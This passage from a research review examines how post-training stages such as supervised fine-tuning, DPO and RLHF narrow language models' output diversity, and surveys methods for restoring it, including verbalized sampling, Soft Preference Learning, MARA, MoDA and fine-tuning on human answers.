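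Fine-tuning on varied examples can reverse this narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. They started with four instruction-tuned models. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's answers, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on human solutions lowered the ratios that were above 1 and raised those below it, bringing both closer to 1.

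They also prove that the gap between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are. No such guarantee holds for RLHF, whose optimum is narrow. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only bring the model closer to that optimum.

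### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The most detailed evidence on which stages of training reduce variety comes from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released checkpoints saved after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 of these checkpoints in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. All had about 7 billion parameters, and the 15 tasks included summarization, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

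The checkpoints belong to three lines of models trained from the same base model. Think models reason in writing before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100.

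| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues say variety changed differently in Think and Instruct because of their training data. Think's example answers came from just two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Think's outputs already had little variety before DPO, so DPO could not reduce it much further.

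The developers of the Instruct model started its supervised fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, rather than the base model. The Think model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning on the broader data raised that to 62%. This fits the idea that varied examples can restore diversity, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

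The 93% doesn't show that RLHF preserves diversity, because the reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct lines rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a math problem, and has no KL penalty. Preferences are used in the DPO stage, which lowered Instruct's diversity by 23 points. RL-Zero also changed the model much less. On a single attempt at grade-school math problems, the base model answered correctly 56% of the time, the RL-Zero models 50% to 61%, and Think 93%. A model that behaves much as it did before training will keep most of its variety. Reinforcement learning can still narrow outputs a great deal when one strategy dominates. On the same math problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

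Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once across all answers and once across only the correct ones. If diversity fell by 0.20 across all answers but by 0.12 across correct ones, 60% of the drop would be genuine narrowing and the rest would come from removing errors.

The genuine share was 83% for following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and under 10% for two sets of programming problems. The figures for code may be low partly because the measure relied on text embeddings, which can miss differences in how programs work. When the researchers instead compared the structure of correct programs, Think's programs were much more alike than the base model's. This is closer to what Wu and colleagues found with a plagiarism detector.

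Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so the same split isn't possible for them. In comparisons judged by another model, Think and Instruct stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time, but they were 63% less diverse. Their wording became more varied while their meanings became more similar. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values, Think's responses were 78% less diverse than the base model's.

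The narrowing in the Think models is in their parameters and doesn't seem to come from their written reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed that reasoning, accuracy on the six checkable tasks fell by 8% to 32%, but the answers became hardly any more varied.

### Are base models already narrow?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that alignment tuning reveals and amplifies a narrowness that pretraining has already produced. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 about 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors to teach it the format. None of the metaphors were about the five test topics. The model still strongly favored certain metaphors for those topics, most often comparing time to a river and doubt to a shadow, so it must have learned these associations in pretraining.

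They then added one new metaphor per topic. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it compared time to a sandwich or hope to ice cream, the model never used it. Repeating the sandwich metaphor five to seven times worked, so fine-tuning can make a new metaphor common, though not easily.

In one test, a short phrase narrowed base models' outputs without any training. The models gave varied answers when asked only to complete a metaphor about time. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the same request, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and two other base models compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

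This needn't contradict the book-review results. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and the opening of a helpful assistant's reply may lead it to imitate a conventional one. Wu and colleagues gave their base model no such opening and got varied reviews. On this view, alignment tuning makes the model always write as the assistant. This also explains why Springer and colleagues could find more varied outputs from larger base models, since they too tested the models without an assistant's opening.

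The evidence for a general claim is still limited. It covers one task and five topics, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and includes no human answers for comparison. Many people, too, would call time a river or a thief if asked for a metaphor on the spot. Recent pretraining data may also contain a lot of chatbot writing, so some of the narrowness in newer base models could come from the alignment tuning of older models.

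### Can lost perspectives still be prompted?

A model that favors one view by default may still express another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether tuning also damages that ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable choices, each reflecting one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side, then tested them on new questions.

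With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the side they were trained on for nearly every question. With more training, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. RLHF and DPO had the same two effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the models even less likely to follow those instructions, as one would expect if the penalty preserves variety. The models could express the other side for longer in free-form answers, and some could still argue for it there after they had stopped picking it as an option.

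Most failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which answer matched the view they had been asked to take, not because they refused. When Dierking and colleagues trained the worst-affected Llama models just to identify the matching answer, the models' success at following instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default view mostly stayed the same. So the ability was fairly easy to restore, though the similar wording of the training questions and the test questions may have helped.

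Developers of commercial models don't normally train on one side of a single value, so this experiment shows what heavy one-sided tuning can do, not how much today's chatbots have lost. Llama-2-chat could clearly still write negative book reviews, since it produced uniformly hostile ones when Wu and colleagues asked for them. But this is little help to someone who wants to know whether a novel is any good, because they would have to choose the verdict before asking for the review.

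## Attempts to restore diversity

### Sampling, personas and a small fine-tuning run

Wu and colleagues first tried remedies that leave the model unchanged. They asked Llama-2-chat to write reviews as if it were one of ten celebrities, such as Margaret Atwood or Neil deGrasse Tyson. At a temperature of 1.2 with no top-p cut-off, the share of books whose reviews were all positive fell from 82.1% to 58.1%. For human reviewers, the share was 2.8%. The same prompt barely affected OpenAI's models. The share fell from 100% to 98.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 100% to 97.6% for GPT-4.

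Raising the temperature further made much of the text unreadable. At 1.5, again with no top-p cut-off, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's ordinary reviews and 39% of its celebrity reviews passed the perplexity test for readable text. Setting top-p to 0.9 kept 99% of the reviews readable, but they were still much more positive than human ones.

Wu and colleagues also tried starting at a temperature of 10 and lowering it to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens, hoping that an unusual opening would lead to a different kind of review. The reviews varied less in sentiment and topic than those generated at a fixed temperature of 1.2. At a temperature of 10, an 80–20 choice between two words becomes 53–47, so the opening is close to random. Perhaps a random opening gives the model no particular opinion to continue, so it returns to its usual review.

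Describing ten kinds of reader, including a "critical literature professor", produced about as much variety as the celebrity prompts, and letting the model invent its own personas produced less. Asking for a "critical" review helped most, for both Llama-2-chat and GPT-4, but still left a large gap. "Critical" can mean either analytical or unfavorable, so this prompt may have increased variety partly by suggesting that the review should be negative.

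Changing the sampling settings also left the code solutions much alike. Telling GPT-4 that it was a grandmaster of competitive programming made it less accurate, so the researchers dropped that prompt.

Llama-2-chat writes negative reviews on request, so anyone who wants one can ask. Wu and colleagues argue, however, that users can steer only the attributes they think of. If a historical novel gets its dates wrong and the model's reviews never mention it, a reader who doesn't know about the errors won't think to ask. Their point is convincing for topics and arguments, but less so for sentiment, which most readers know can vary.

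The fine-tuning run on 360 Goodreads reviews was also a possible remedy, but the chat model stayed skewed toward praise. This should have been an easy test, because Wu and colleagues asked for reviews of the same books they had trained on. They went through the data three times, adjusting only a small set of added parameters, and concluded that fine-tuning only partly relieves the effects of RLHF. Later work suggests that 360 examples may have been too few.

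### Asking for several answers at once

Generative monoculture is defined by comparison with human writing, but the main results for most later remedies show only that a model's outputs became more varied than before or than those of other models. The exceptions are studies that fine-tune models on human answers.

The simplest of the later remedies is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed to work around raters' preference for familiar text. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. A typical response to this request is a list of different jokes, whereas the most typical response to a direct request is one well-known joke. The method needs no training and works with models that users can reach only through a company's website. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as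 with a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list of answers rather than for their probabilities, at least on simple questions with many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to such questions. With otherwise matching prompts and up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers after the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. The result could be different for stories and opinions, because nobody can list all the correct ones.

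The drawbacks are longer output and an extra decision. Five reviews of a novel take five times as long to read as one, and if software shows the user only one, someone has to decide how to choose it.

### Changing the training objective

Two other remedies alter the objective that makes RLHF concentrate its outputs. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities:

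KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the model gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. Standard RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximizes

E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The best possible model is then

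π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer a positive review, but ordinary RLHF, with α and β both at 0.1, makes 98% of the reviews positive. Raising α to 0.2 lowers that share to 88%, and raising α to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the raters' split.

In Soft Preference Learning, the ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole answers. It flattens the probabilities of complete answers, but the best ones remain the most likely. This is gentler than ordinary temperature, which raises the chance of an odd word at every step. If each of a review's 500 tokens has a 1 in 500 chance of being nonsense, only 37% of reviews will contain no nonsense.

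Slocum and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and asking it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After ordinary DPO, the model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced more names but also fragments of code. With α set to twice β, the model gained similar variety with much less damage to the text. The method also gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality in general chat than DPO at a raised temperature.

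Quality still fell when α was large, and the best results came from settings well short of proportional representation. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noisy ratings contribute to this, because a large α also passes raters' mistakes on to the model. Developers also have to choose α during training, whereas users can change the temperature at any time.

A more basic problem for book reviews is that the method, even at its most faithful, reproduces what raters prefer to read rather than what reviewers wrote. If 60% of raters prefer positive reviews regardless of the book, 60% of the model's reviews will be positive even for a novel that nearly everyone hated.

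The second change deals with answers that earn equal rewards but start with unequal probabilities. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which raises the rewards of good answers that are rare under the reference model. Setting the probabilities of two answers equal in the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the condition

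r(a) − r(b) = β log(π_ref(b) / π_ref(a))

MARA picks a good answer that is already common, the anchor, and raises the rewards of the other good answers until all of them are equally likely. Suppose two correct programs have the same reward, but the reference model is nine times as likely to produce one as the other. If β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the rarer program needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, to become equally likely. Answers that aren't good enough get no bonus. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

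MARA doesn't aim to match the human distribution either. If human programmers also favored the first program nine to one, the trained model would use the second far more often than they do. That may help in exploring many solutions, but the same effect in book reviews would misrepresent readers' opinions. MARA also needs a reliable test of which answers are good. Code has one, but a reward model that favors praise might score every hostile review too low to receive the bonus.

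### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning on human answers trains a model to match the human distribution directly. Skobelev and colleagues found that four models fine-tuned this way approached human levels of variety on three social surveys. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, the typical rate at which two of a model's answers matched was within 10% of the human rate for every model on every survey.

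Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could reduce diversity further. One Qwen model started close to the human level, but early in fine-tuning its answers to one survey matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's did. Its diversity recovered as the dataset grew. Wu and colleagues used only 360 reviews, well below 3,000, so their result doesn't show that fine-tuning fails. But a survey answer is a single choice from a short list, and a model may need far more examples to learn the range of opinion in long reviews.

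A matching rate also can't show whether the model has the right mix of answers. If 80% of people say yes to a question and the model says no 80% of the time, the two rates are identical. For programs, the human solutions had all passed the tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the models' variety may have come from wrong answers.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Nelson Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the share of people who gave each answer, using a set of 1,506 survey questions about politics, religion and culture. On questions left out of the training, the average distance between the model's distribution of answers and people's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole set. Adjusting the temperature can make a model's top answer less likely but can't change which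 answer ranks first, and the best single temperature only reduced the distance to 0.17.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which come with answers from 100 people. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on new questions only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The fine-tuned model also lost its ability to write creatively, so training that restores variety on one task can damage performance on another. Jo mentions that the method could be used to match Goodreads reviews, but neither study tried this.

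### Rewarding variety

Reinforcement learning can also reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA). During training, one model answers each prompt six times, each time with instructions that assign it a different numbered role, such as "You are role 3". Each answer receives a reward for quality and a second reward for how much its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five. An answer receives the second reward only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Penalties discourage tricks such as padding an answer or switching languages.

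The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how to make them differ. Users who want one ordinary answer leave the role out. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the original Qwen model gave 18 different shades and the MoDA version gave 40. With written reasoning turned off, the average distance between answers on four open-ended benchmarks rose from 0.164 to 0.419, and accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Assigning roles without the training had a much smaller effect. Training for diversity alone produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

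The size of the gain in diversity depends heavily on the measure. The distance between embeddings, which the training rewarded, rose by 156%. The gain was only 13% on a separate classifier trained to judge whether two answers differ in meaning. Quality fell on some tasks, including one that asked for ideas for future research papers.

The variety MoDA adds can be odd. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of them had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These answers are more varied, but *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly thriller, fits the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*. MoDA was compared only with other models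 and methods, not with a sample of human answers, which would show which suggestions people make and how often.

### When variety is wanted

Applying any of these methods to every request would do harm. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types by what kind of variation would be useful. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country has one correct answer, so responses should not vary. Responses to a math problem should all reach the same answer but could use different methods. Responses to a request for advice could offer different points of view.

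Their remedy is to have the model classify the request, then tell it which kind of difference to aim for. They tested this on 344 prompts, taking five answers to each. For questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the task-specific instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave a single answer. On math problems, the general requests produced no real variety in method, while the task-specific ones produced two or three methods.

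Jain and colleagues also argue that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come largely from poor measurement. When they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, more variety came with much lower quality. When they used measures suited to each task, the loss of quality was small. However, other language models judged both the variety and the quality, and they looked for the same kinds of difference that the prompts had asked for. In a study with 22 people, the models' judgments of which answers differed agreed closely with the human judgments.

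The method depends on classifying requests correctly, which the commercial models did about 85% of the time and the open models only about 50%. The method also only partly addresses the objection that users can't ask for what they haven't thought of. A reader no longer has to request different views of a novel, but the model may still leave out a view it rarely generates.

Restoring the full range of human writing could also bring back toxic content, as Wu and colleagues warn. The mathematics of Soft Preference Learning shows why. Amplifying majority preferences removes abuse along with minority opinions, so weakening that amplification lets both back in. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give an abusive or a polite reply, and 5% of raters prefer the abusive one. Ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1 would produce the abusive reply about once in six trillion answers. Soft Preference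 Learning with α at 1 would produce it once in 20.

MoDA's quality threshold could exclude some harmful answers, but *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that its diverse mode may still produce misleading or unsafe ones. Fine-tuning on human writing gives developers more direct control, because they can delete abusive reviews from the training data and keep the merely hostile ones. But the model then learns to match the edited data, and a careless filter could remove the harsh but fair reviews that the fine-tuning was supposed to restore.
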